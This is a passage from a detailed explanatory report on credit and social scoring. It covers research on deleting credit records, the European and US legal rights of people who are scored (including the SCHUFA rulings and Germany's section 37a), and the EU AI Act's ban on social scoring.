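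Swedish employers could see only whether a person had missed any payments, while banks could also see how many. After the records of missed payments were deleted, banks increased lending only to people who had missed many, but employment rose about equally for people who had missed few or many. Bos and colleagues conclude that employers had probably been treating one missed payment much like a long series of them.

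American results are different. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019) used the fact that credit bureaus remove one type of bankruptcy from people's files after seven years and another after ten. Three years after the earlier removal, people's credit card limits had risen by $1,328 from an average of $2,784. But tax records for 3.5 million people ruled out an increase in employment of more than 0.4 percentage points. One likely reason is that about a fifth of American households were behind on their debts, compared with around 1% in Sweden, so a bad mark is weaker evidence about an American.

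Dobbie and colleagues also looked at people whose bankruptcy had just dropped off their credit reports. They were almost twice as likely as others to fall behind on a mortgage, but just as likely to have a job three years later. Removing the record therefore deprives lenders of useful information but employers of almost none.

Student loan defaults follow the same pattern as bankruptcies. *Credit Scars* (Briones, 2025) found that removing these defaults from credit reports after seven years raised American borrowers' scores by about 15 points, from an average of 555, and that more of these borrowers then took out mortgages, car loans and credit cards.

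### Who pays for a fresh start?

When lenders can no longer tell who has defaulted, they have to treat everyone as somewhat risky. Imagine 1,000 people who each want to borrow €1,000 for a year. 800 have clean records and a 5% risk of default, and 200 have an old default and a 25% risk. If a defaulter repays nothing, the lender has to charge the first group €53 each in interest and the second €333 to cover its losses. Once the old defaults disappear from the records, everyone appears to have a 9% risk and pays €99. The people with a past default save €234 each, and the others pay €46 more, so some of the others may decide not to borrow.

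In 2012, a Chilean law made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, about a fifth of the country's adults. For *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (2018), Liberman, Neilson, Opazo and Zimmerman trained one model with the deleted records and another without them, to see whose predicted risk had changed. People who now looked safer borrowed 11.8% more than they otherwise would have, and people who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Among people who had never defaulted, the law hurt poorer people with short credit histories the most. Zimmerman warns in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that restricting information often hurts the kinds of people it is supposed to help.

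The costs are not always so large. In 2017 American credit bureaus deleted public records other than bankruptcies, such as court judgments over debts. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that people whose records were deleted were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later. Among people who had no such records to delete, some credit shifted away from groups in which the records had been common. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* estimates that removing old bankruptcies from credit reports transfers about $19 million a year to the people who had them, at a net cost to society of about $598,000, or three cents per dollar transferred. Most of the $19 million comes from other borrowers, who get slightly worse terms.

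Deleting information can also have no effect. In April 2023 the American credit bureaus stopped reporting unpaid medical bills below $500. Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports*, compared people whose bills were just above and just below that limit. They found no improvement in scores, credit limits or repayment over two years, and could rule out a rise of more than about 5.5 points in the average score. An earlier version of the paper found no harm to other borrowers either. Medical bills hardly help to predict default once a lender has the rest of the file, so hiding them changes little. In January 2025 a US regulator ordered the removal of larger medical bills too, but a court struck down the rule that July.

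In lending, deleting a record helps people mainly when the record was informative, and that is also when it raises costs for others. A time limit on records is still defensible as a modest form of insurance, because anyone can lose a job or fall ill, but the Chilean results are a reason not to delete recent defaults all at once. The case for keeping old defaults from employers is stronger, because these records can keep people out of work but give employers little information about them. However, American bans on credit checks seem to have hurt Black applicants.

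### What scores replaced

Before lenders used formulas, credit depended heavily on a loan officer's opinion. In 1972, a US government commission heard testimony that lenders ignored some or all of a wife's income, and that some asked couples about birth control. A scorecard gives the same points to everyone with the same attributes. Dobbie and colleagues note that supporters say the spread of credit reports opened up lending to minority communities that had been shut out. Other things also changed in those decades, including the law.

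Scoring can reduce some people's access to credit. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013) studied an American car finance company that introduced automated scoring. Its profits rose by about $1,000 per loan, partly because it turned away more of the riskiest applicants and partly because it offered safer ones larger loans for better cars.

The best argument for scores may be that outsiders can test them. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2018) point out in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that an investigator can change one fact in an application and run the model again. Nobody can do that with a loan officer, who may not know why she refused a loan. Journalists tested Rotterdam's welfare model this way, but only because the city gave them the model. When a model is kept secret, outsiders can't test its scores any more easily than they can test an official's decisions.

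This defence justifies using a score to decide on a loan, but it doesn't justify letting the same score influence who gets a job, or including data on payments for marriage counselling in a lender's model.

### Which data do people think it fair to use?

Most people don't accept that a fact is fair to use simply because it predicts something. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat (2021) asked a representative sample of Americans to rate how fair it was for car insurers and lenders to use kinds of information such as credit scores, browsing history and changes of address. They considered some kinds much fairer than others, even though she told them that the information predicted insurance claims or loan defaults.

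In their own words, respondents asked whether the data was logically connected to the outcome. They also objected to categories that lump together people who differ morally. For example, scoring people on a change of address puts Lena, who moved for a job, in the same band as someone who left without paying the rent. An earlier Pew Research Center survey, from 2018, found that 68% of Americans thought it unacceptable for companies to compute a personal finance score from many types of consumer data.

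Such surveys can't settle what is fair, and the respondents did not have to weigh their answers against a higher premium. People may also be wrong about which facts have a logical connection with risk. But similar intuitions have already shaped policy. In *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), Kiviat studied how American state officials argued over credit records in car insurance. Insurers showed them that the records predicted claims. The officials wanted to know why, and whether drivers were to blame for their bad credit. Many states now let customers ask for an exception if an event such as a divorce, a serious illness or a job loss damaged their credit. The exception applies even if people who have been through a divorce do make more claims.

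## What rights does the law give people who are scored?

European and American law mostly gives people rights to find out what a company knows about them, to correct it, and to get an explanation or a review after a refusal. Neither gives anyone a right to a loan or a good score. The strongest rights in Europe depend on whether a decision was automated, while those in the United States depend on whether a company used a credit report or refused credit.

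### Is a score a decision?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask any company for a copy of the data it holds about them. The company must also tell them, usually within a month, where it got the data and who has received it. It must correct anything that is wrong.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a computer alone if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly agreed to it, or an EU or national law allows it and includes safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 also lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

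In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument that only the lender had made a decision about OQ, the woman who was refused a loan (case C-634/21). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The judges reasoned that otherwise people like OQ could not get an explanation from either company.

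Under the ruling, SCHUFA could still produce credit scores, but it needed one of the three exceptions. The judges seriously doubted that Germany's existing law on scoring provided a valid one. They did not explain how a refused customer, who can't see how the bank makes its decisions, could prove that it had drawn strongly on the score.

On the same day, the court limited how long SCHUFA could keep a record of a bankruptcy. When a bankrupt person is released from their remaining debts, Germany's public register records the release and deletes the entry after six months. SCHUFA had kept a copy for three years. The court held that a credit bureau may not keep such an entry longer than the public register does. Earlier that year, SCHUFA had already cut the period to six months.

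### What counts as an explanation?

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had found that the customer might not pay. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the credit bureau that ran the check, would not fully explain the result, saying its method was a trade secret.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the customer had a right to know which procedure and principles the bureau had actually applied to the customer's data (case C-203/22). A complicated formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that a bureau could instead say how much the result would have changed with different data. For example, SCHUFA could tell Jonas that he would have scored 737 instead of 674 without his three enquiries.

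Showing what someone's score would have been without each piece of data can hide the data that lowered it. If a person has two unpaid bills and either is enough to ruin their score, removing only one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. In 2025, a Bavarian court ordered SCHUFA to give a woman this kind of explanation, and dealt with the problem by requiring SCHUFA to group such items and remove them together.

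The Court of Justice also limited companies' use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that wants to keep information secret must show it to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had allowed SCHUFA to keep its formula secret (Blasek, 2025).

### The German judgments of October 2026

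The first big test of these rulings in Germany concerned a letter SCHUFA sent a man in October 2023, listing all the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months. In reply to enquiries from a single bank, SCHUFA had put the probability that he would meet his obligations at anywhere from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain the difference. According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), the higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell him the weights of the criteria that influenced his score most and to explain how informative the score was, but did not require it to disclose the algorithm.

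On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice overturned this order and those in three similar cases, and sent all four cases back to Dresden. It agreed that SCHUFA's calculation was a decision made by a computer, but held that the man could demand an explanation only if another company had relied decisively on the score when deciding about a contract with him. The Dresden judges had thought it irrelevant whether the score had affected him. SCHUFA says it does not send its "base score" to companies and calculates it only to inform the person concerned. If the Dresden court finds this is true, people will have no right under the GDPR to an explanation of that score.

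The Federal Court also found parts of the Dresden order too vague, including the phrase about the most influential criteria. The claimants can now reword their demands.

SCHUFA won the appeal, but the Federal Court made it much easier for refused customers to prove their case. Suppose SCHUFA sends Jonas's score to a phone company on Monday and the company turns him down on Wednesday. Jonas only has to show that both happened. The court will then presume that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on that. The presumption also applies if the refusal comes from a company affiliated with the one that received the score.

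Pfitzer lists six appeal courts that had set stricter standards. SCHUFA can't defeat the presumption by pointing out that the law requires banks to run their own credit checks, because that requirement doesn't show how much weight a bank gives the score in practice.

If a customer does have a right to an explanation, SCHUFA's 2023 letters did not satisfy it. They listed kinds of data, such as earlier payment problems, and rated each from "++" down to "–". SCHUFA would have to explain how it arrives at these ratings and how it weighs the kinds of data against each other. It would also have to explain obvious discrepancies, such as the very different scores it sent to the same bank. Nicolas (2026) notes in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the Dresden court will decide how detailed the explanation must be.

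News outlets disagreed about who had won. According to Nicolas's headline, the court had sided with the data collectors, while taz's *Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* (2026) reported that SCHUFA had to become more transparent. SCHUFA presented the judgments as a success. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, thinks they bring clarity but also higher hurdles. The hurdles are higher than in Dresden but lower than many refused customers had faced in other appeal courts.

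Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, compares the presumption to lightning and thunder, because the court assumes that a score caused a refusal that came soon after it. She welcomes this part of the judgments but objects that people can look inside the scoring system only after it has hurt them, which turns a right to control one's own data into a way of limiting damage afterwards. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants to check their score before applying for a mortgage. For credit scores in Germany, however, a new law removed much of the problem a month after the judgments.

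### Germany's new law on scoring

Since 20 November 2026, section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act has provided a legal basis for scoring, subject to conditions. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) contains the version that its legal affairs committee approved in April. That version covers scores that companies use to decide about contracts, and credit bureaus' predictions of whether people can and will pay.

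Such scores may not use:

- sensitive data as defined by the GDPR, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin
- a person's age, sex or name
- data from a person's use of social networks
- payments into and out of bank accounts
- address data

The law also bars companies from scoring children. Companies must be able to show, using a recognised statistical method, that the data they use help predict the behaviour in question, and they may not use the score for anything else.

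Under Germany's new law, a lender can't put a code for the customer's street, such as Mosaic's, into a credit score, or guess at ethnicity from a surname. The old law allowed companies to use addresses as long as a score did not depend on them alone. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, objected that the ban on address data has no exceptions and said that the draft would not create the intended legal certainty. The section containing the ban does not define "address data", so it is unclear whether SCHUFA's new score may still award up to 94 points for how long someone has lived at an address. The length of a stay does not reveal where anyone lives, but SCHUFA needs address records to calculate it.

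The ban on using bank payment data deprives lenders of information that could have helped people with thin files, such as Jonas. A lender might argue that it can still use such data with his explicit consent, since the section leaves the GDPR's consent exception in place, but the wording doesn't settle this.

People no longer have to wait for a refusal before they can ask how their score works. On request, a company that creates scores must tell them:

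- which of their data and which criteria it used
- the weights of the criteria with the most influence
- how informative the particular score is
- which scores it has produced and who received them

The company must keep the necessary information for a year. People can contest a decision based on a score, give their own view, and have a human decide.

The second and third items closely match the Dresden order that the Federal Court found too vague. The court had also held that the GDPR gives people no right to know how informative a score is. The new law provides that right, but judges will probably have to work out what it means. SCHUFA's published points table already explains much about the weights, but Jonas could reasonably argue that his score isn't very informative unless SCHUFA also tells him the risk of default.

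### What lenders have to do

Section 37a came into force together with the German law implementing the EU's Consumer Credit Directive. That law requires lenders to base credit checks on relevant and accurate information about the customer's income, spending and other financial circumstances. The information must also be necessary and proportionate to the loan, so a shop selling a refrigerator on credit has less reason to look through someone's finances than a bank lending €50,000.

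If the check involves automated processing, the customer can ask for a person to get involved. The customer then has the right to a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision, to respond, and to ask the lender to reconsider. A lender that turns someone down must say so without delay and, if the check was automated, tell the customer about the right to a human assessment.

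The new rules also cover many "buy now, pay later" offers. In the version the Bundestag committee approved, a shop is exempt from most of the German rules if it gives customers up to 50 days to pay, at no extra charge and without involving another lender. For large online shops, the limit is 14 days. An offer to spread the price of a refrigerator over twelve months would therefore be covered, even without interest.

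The committee also proposed a resolution calling on the government to draft a law under which people who have recovered from cancer would not have to tell lenders or insurers about it after a certain time. France, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Portugal already have such laws, usually with a ten-year limit.

### Reasons or mechanisms?

A customer can receive an accurate explanation and still not know whether to complain. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes tools that lenders can use to explain complex models. One of them, LIME, builds a simpler model that approximates the complex one for cases like the customer's. It might show that being 55 contributed 40% to a rejection. Another kind of tool searches for changes that would reverse the result. It might show that the bank would have approved the same customer at 50.

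The customer can't learn from either answer whether the bank was allowed to count age in this way. Górski therefore argues that the right to an explanation should include a justification, meaning the reasons the decision is acceptable under legal and social norms. He bases this mainly on the Consumer Credit Directive, because the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act applies only where no other EU law provides one.

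He is right that people need a justification to contest a decision. Lena can't do much with a list of weights unless she also knows why the shop thinks a recent move is relevant to her ability to pay. But a lender can write a plausible justification for almost any refusal after the event. To check whether the stated reason affected the score, a customer or a court has to look at how the model works. People should therefore get a justification as well as a technical explanation.

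### Credit reports and refusals in the United States

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers reports that companies use to decide about credit, insurance, jobs and housing, whether a person or a computer makes the decision. People can see their files, and the three big credit bureaus offer free reports online every week. If someone disputes an entry, the bureau usually has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify.

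A lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit report must send them an adverse-action notice. The notice names the bureau and gives the score the lender used, along with the main factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. It must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and can't explain it. The person can get a free copy of the report. The Court of Justice takes almost the opposite view of the bureau's role, holding that a bureau can make the decision simply by calculating the score.

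Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender must decide on an application and notify the applicant within 30 days. If it turns them down, it must give its specific reasons or tell them they can ask for those reasons. It can't just say that their score was too low. A typical notice might list "length of residence" and "number of recent inquiries", so the applicant learns what counted against them but not by how much.

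The same law bars lenders from discriminating by race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or, in most circumstances, age. A statistically sound score may use age if being 62 or older does not count against the applicant. In Germany, section 37a bars scores from using age at all.

American courts also limit some rights to people whom an error has visibly harmed. In Sergio Ramirez's lawsuit over TransUnion's false terrorist-list warnings, the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that only people whose reports had gone to businesses could claim damages for the inaccurate files. The other 6,332 people in the suit could not, because the warnings about them had stayed in a database. Hubrig's complaint about the German judgments would apply here too, although Americans can see and dispute an error before anyone relies on it.

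### Discrimination without intent

For decades, American regulators applied the Equal Credit Opportunity Act even to lending rules that nobody meant to be discriminatory. If a rule turned away many more Black applicants than white ones, the lender had to show that the rule served a legitimate business need. Even then, the rule could be illegal if another one would have met that need with a smaller gap. This standard, called disparate-impact liability, gave lenders a reason to look for equally accurate models with smaller differences between groups.

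In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. That November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main regulator of consumer lending, proposed changing its rules to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. Deliberate discrimination would remain illegal, including the deliberate use of a proxy for race.

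A regulator can stop bringing such cases, but it can't settle what the Act means, even with a final rule. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact, and since 2024 judges haven't had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A separate law, the Fair Housing Act, covers mortgages and rented homes, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can sue under it over disparate impact. Tenants used that law in the SafeRent case.

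States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. Its model had used the average loan default rate at the college each applicant attended, which the attorney general said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Lena could make a similar complaint about being judged by what other people did, but the attorney general's case relied on the effect on whole groups, which is much easier to bring to court.

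### New state laws and Britain's reform

Several states give people rights that go beyond credit reports. Since July 2025, Minnesota has let people question the result of profiling that led to an important decision about them. The company must tell them the reason and, if possible, what they could have done to get a different result. They can also correct the data and have the company reconsider. From January 2027, California will require companies that use automated systems to make important decisions, such as those about housing, jobs or loans, to tell people in advance, explain the system's logic on request and often let them opt out.

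These rights protect loan applicants less than they seem to, because both states exempt much of the data that federal credit-reporting and financial privacy laws already cover. Colorado passed the first broad state law against discrimination by automated systems in 2024, but the legislature postponed it before it took effect. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

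Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets companies make most such decisions without meeting one of the three European exceptions. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. People must still be able to find out about a decision, comment on it, contest it and get a human to look at it. The Court of Justice's two rulings on credit scores came after Brexit, so British courts can consider them but don't have to follow them.

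### Lena's refusal in Germany and America

Suppose Lena applies to pay for a refrigerator in instalments in December 2026, and the shop automatically rejects her because of a credit bureau's score. The table compares what she could do in Germany and in a typical American state.

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What the shop must tell her without being asked | That it has refused her, that the check was automated and that she can ask for a human assessment | Its main reasons or her right to ask for them, plus the bureau's name, her score and the main factors that lowered it |
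| What she can get from the credit bureau | Her data, the weights that matter most, how informative the score is and who received it | Her file and where the data came from, but no weights |
| What she can do if an entry is wrong | Demand a correction | Dispute it, usually with an answer within 30 days |
| What she can do if every entry is true | Give her side and have a human decide | Ask the shop to reconsider, which it doesn't have to do |
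| Whether the score may use her age | No | Yes, within limits |

The American rules would give Lena useful information sooner. She might learn from the notice that she had moved too recently and opened too many accounts, without having to know which rights to invoke. If the bureau had mixed up her file with someone else's, that information could be enough to solve the problem.

But Lena's file is correct. She did move five months ago and open two accounts, so an American bureau would have nothing to fix. In Germany she could tell someone at the shop that she had moved for a job and had never missed a bill, neither of which the score fully reflects. That person would have to consider what she said but could still refuse her. Neither country's law clearly requires the shop to tell her she was 40 points short.

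## Which kinds of social scoring does the European Union ban?

Since 2 February 2025, the EU has banned AI-based scores that lead to people being treated badly for unrelated or minor things, but it has not banned all scoring. A shop may still refuse to sell a customer a refrigerator in instalments because of her credit score, but a welfare office may not select someone for a fraud check because of her partner's nationality.

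The ban is in Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that lawmakers did not change this wording when they amended other parts of the Act in July 2026.

### The parts of the ban

A practice is illegal only if it meets all five of these conditions:

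1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people, or groups of people, over a certain period of time.
3. It uses their social behaviour, or personal characteristics that are known, inferred or predicted.
4. The resulting score leads to worse treatment.
5. The treatment takes place in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

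*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (European Commission, 2025) is the main guide to these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The second condition is meant to exclude one-off ratings that use data from a single situation. A system that uses cameras and motion sensors in a refugee camp to estimate who might run away could meet the condition.

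The third condition excludes very little. Social behaviour includes paying debts, volunteering and obeying traffic rules, and personal characteristics include a person's address, income, health and type of car. The condition covers characteristics that someone gives the system, such as an age on a form, characteristics inferred from other facts, as when a data broker guesses ethnicity from a surname, and characteristics predicted from patterns, such as a person's reliability.

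The fourth condition is broad too. Someone who faces an extra inspection is worse off than other people, even if the inspection does no harm. The score need only play a large enough part in the treatment, and a different organisation may have produced it. The European Commission adds that a system can break the ban if it could lead to such treatment, so authorities could stop a company from selling it before it harms anyone.

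Many scores meet the second, third and fourth conditions, so most disputes will be about the fifth or about whether the system counts as AI.

The European Commission's first draft of the ban, from April 2021, covered only scores of people's "trustworthiness" that public authorities used or had others produce for them. That June, the EU's data protection authorities pointed out that companies such as social media platforms could also score people, and called for a ban on every type of social scoring. The member states' governments dropped the limit to public authorities in their version of December 2022, and the European Parliament did the same in June 2023. The final version also leaves out the word "trustworthiness", so a company can break the ban with a score that doesn't rate anyone's character.

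### Examples on both sides

The European Commission gives examples of what it considers banned and allowed:

| Area | Banned | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Choosing whose tax return to inspect by people's social habits or internet connections | Using income and assets |
| Welfare | Estimating fraud risk from a spouse's nationality, social media or performance at work | Using lawfully collected data that matter for the benefit |
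| Insurance | Setting a life insurance premium by unrelated spending data from a bank | Raising a car insurance premium in proportion to dangerous driving |
| Credit | Deciding on a housing loan by unrelated personal characteristics | Scoring people on income, spending and debts, within consumer law |
| Online platforms | Combining user ratings with other data in an AI system that meets all the conditions | Averaging passengers' ratings of a driver |

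Most of these examples depend on whether the data are relevant. The Commission asks whether the data have an "apparent connection" with the purpose of the score, but does not explain whether a statistical connection is enough. A spouse's nationality might well predict errors in benefit claims in some town's records, but the Commission still treats it as irrelevant. The Americans in Kiviat's survey on fair uses of data made a similar distinction.

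In other examples, the punishment is too harsh. A city may not use an AI score to withdraw benefits from residents because they returned library books late, put out their rubbish on the wrong day or did too little volunteering. A child protection agency may not use one to take children away from their parents over missed doctor's appointments and traffic fines. A tax office that behaved as the Dutch one did in the childcare benefits scandal would violate the ban on both grounds, because it would use irrelevant data and ruin families over small mistakes.

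If an authority checks a system, the company or public body has to show that its data are relevant and its treatment of people is proportionate. This helps people who can't see how their score was calculated. But the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high.

### Is a points table an "AI system"?

The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. An explanatory passage in the Act excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. It is hard to say whether a credit scorecard counts as AI under this definition, because adding up Jonas's 674 points takes no inference, but a statistician derived the points from data on earlier borrowers.

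Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, traces the confusion over what counts as AI through the drafts of the AI Act. The first draft listed statistical methods as AI, and a later one named logistic regression, the usual method for scorecards, as a kind of machine learning. The final Act mentions neither. The Commission's separate guidelines on the definition of AI suggest that logistic regression falls outside it because the method can infer but does not go beyond "basic data processing". But according to the Act, a system that can infer does go beyond basic data processing.

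Poretschkin proposes sorting systems by how much of the rule comes from data:

| Level | What the data determine | Example | AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Rules written by officials | No |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Logistic regression | Unclear |
| 2 | Which of several prepared formulas to use | Automatic choice of attributes | Unclear |
| 3 | The structure of the rule | Decision trees | Yes |
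| 4 | Also how the system represents the facts | Neural networks | Yes |

To test the scheme, Poretschkin built two scorecards from the same records of 150,000 borrowers. An algorithm chose the bands and attributes for the first, while a person chose them for the second and the computer only fitted the regression. Their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.852 and 0.850, as were many of the points they assigned. Both scorecards gave 8 points to borrowers who had never been 30 to 59 days late in the past two years. For one such delay, the first took away 13 points and the second 14.

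The first scorecard reaches level 3 and counts as AI because an algorithm drew its bands. The second stays at level 1 and may not count as AI. The Act could therefore apply to the first and not the second, although an applicant would hardly notice the difference. A lender could avoid the Act by drawing its bands by hand, with almost no loss of accuracy. SCHUFA's published table doesn't show whether a person or an algorithm chose its bands, so nobody can tell from it alone whether the score is an AI system.

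The ban leaves a bigger gap at Level 0 because it covers only AI systems. Australia's Robodebt followed a fixed rule, so a European copy would probably not be an AI system, however many people it harmed. Schemes like Rongcheng's helped to inspire the ban, but a city that copied Rongcheng's list of points would probably also fall outside it, unless the city used AI to collect or combine the records.

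### Three hard cases

Suppose that each of the following systems does count as AI.

The first is SCHUFA's criterion of time at the current address. The European Commission lists a person's address among the characteristics that the ban covers, and moving home is weak evidence about anyone's finances. Jonas has done nothing wrong by moving, so losing 94 points seems disproportionate to his behaviour. In SCHUFA's defence, people usually give their address to a bank or shop when they open an account or buy on credit, so the data come from a related context. There is also a correlation between recent moves and payment problems in SCHUFA's statistics.

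SCHUFA has the better case, mainly because the AI Act is not meant to affect lawful evaluation for a specific purpose. But other laws determine whether the evaluation is lawful. Section 37a bars "address data" from credit scores, and if a German court decides that this includes time at an address, SCHUFA would lose its best argument under the AI Act too. A court would still have to find that the points led to unjustified treatment before the ban applied.

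The second case is an insurer that charges people more because of their lifestyle segment. The ban covers groups and inferred characteristics, so a segment can count as a score. If the segment is based on data from loyalty cards or visits to a pregnancy website, the case closely resembles the Commission's example of the life insurer that uses bank spending. A customer may not share the habits of her segment, in which case the higher price can't be proportionate to anything she did. The insurer could reply that where people live affects their risk of burglary and car accidents, and that the Commission accepts risk scoring as an essential part of insurance.

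In court, an insurer that uses burglary claims in a postcode to price home insurance probably has a good defence, but one that uses shopping habits to price life insurance probably has a poor one, even if the habits predict early death. The life insurer might still argue that its segments are not AI, because Poretschkin puts k-means clustering with a fixed number of groups at level 1. That argument fails if a more complex model then uses the segments to set the price.

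In the third case, the Italian city of Bologna announced a "smart citizen wallet" in 2022. The app would give residents points for things like taking public transport, sorting their rubbish and saving energy. They could exchange the points for discounts. Taking part would be voluntary. Italy's data protection authority opened an inquiry in June 2022.

Rewards can break the ban, because people who don't get them are treated less favourably. The European Commission mentions priority for housing as an example. Bologna's plan also combined behaviour from several areas of life and offered rewards unrelated to it, such as cheap theatre tickets for recycling. But the Commission allows an online shop to give faster refunds to customers who rarely return things, since everyone else keeps the standard service. By the same reasoning, small discounts in Bologna would probably be legal. Offering nursery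 places or council flats as rewards probably would not be, because residents who can't collect many points, such as disabled people who rarely leave home, would lose something they need.

### Predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) separately bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of their personality traits and characteristics. Police may not, for example, use AI to pick out likely terrorists by age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status alone. The ban would probably also cover a system that rates children as future offenders because a brother or friend has a high risk score.

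The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Judges may therefore use a risk score that includes earlier offences when they decide whether to detain a suspect before trial. The European Commission wants any additional evidence to be "real, substantial and meaningful", so that police cannot get around the ban by adding a token fact.

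Durham's HART would probably have been legal under this rule, even though it used a Mosaic code, because it assessed people already under arrest and relied mostly on their criminal history. Police may also use AI to predict which streets will have burglaries. But if they then use a street's risk to assess someone who lives there, they are predicting a person's behaviour, and the ban can apply.

The rule covers only criminal offences, so it does not stop an authority from predicting minor traffic offences or irregularities in tax returns. It also does not apply to most companies that check customers to protect their own money. It does apply to a bank that screens customers for money laundering because the law requires it, so the bank has to rely on objective, verifiable data.

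### Duties for the scores that remain legal

The Act classes some legal uses of AI as "high-risk". These include assessing people's creditworthiness, setting prices for life and health insurance, and deciding who can receive or keep essential public benefits. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. A credit score already in use by that date must comply only if its design later changes significantly. This gives lenders a reason to introduce new models before the deadline and to change them as little as possible afterwards. Existing systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The ban on social scoring has no exception for older systems.

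The list also has gaps. Checks for financial fraud are exempt from the duties for credit scoring, and car and home insurance are not listed. Respondents to a consultation told the European Commission that the list does not clearly cover the screening of tenants or of customers for phone and energy contracts. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission promises to monitor these areas but does not propose adding them. A European version of SafeRent might therefore have no high-risk duties, although its score could keep someone from renting a home.

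A 2026 change to the Act could help make scores fairer. Developers of any AI system may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The Act previously allowed this only for high-risk systems. Developers must protect the data and delete it afterwards.

### Who enforces the ban?

Each member state chooses one or more market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that also checks product safety. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to these authorities, including people the score has not affected. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

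The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An insurer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €700,000. EU institutions face fines of up to €1.5 million. Each member state decides whether and to what extent its own public authorities can be fined, which weakens a ban originally aimed at governments.

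Sources disagree about when enforcement began. The Future of Privacy Forum gives August 2025, and the European Commission gives August 2026. Under the Act's timetable, the rules on fines have applied since 2 August 2025, but the chapter on inspections and complaints has applied only since 2 August 2026. The ban was therefore binding for 18 months before authorities had all the enforcement powers the Act gives them.

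In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced any action over social scoring. That May, some countries were still choosing their authorities, and the European Commission reported a lack of practical experience with the bans. By the start of December, authorities had held their full powers for only four months, which is little time to investigate a complicated score and impose a fine.

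### Does the ban leave most scoring alone?

Critics can fairly say that the ban changes little. Credit scoring, insurance pricing, fraud checks, targeted advertising and police risk scores all remain legal if they use relevant data and treat people proportionately. Many of the clearest examples of banned scoring were already illegal. Dutch authorities and courts acted against the childcare model and SyRI without relying on the AI Act, and Poland dropped a system for profiling unemployed people after it was found unconstitutional.

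Defenders of the ban reply that other laws govern social scoring that the ban doesn't cover. The Future of Privacy Forum points to the GDPR, which generally stops companies from collecting data for one purpose and using it for an incompatible one. The Consumer Credit Directive and laws on discrimination and unfair commercial practices also apply.

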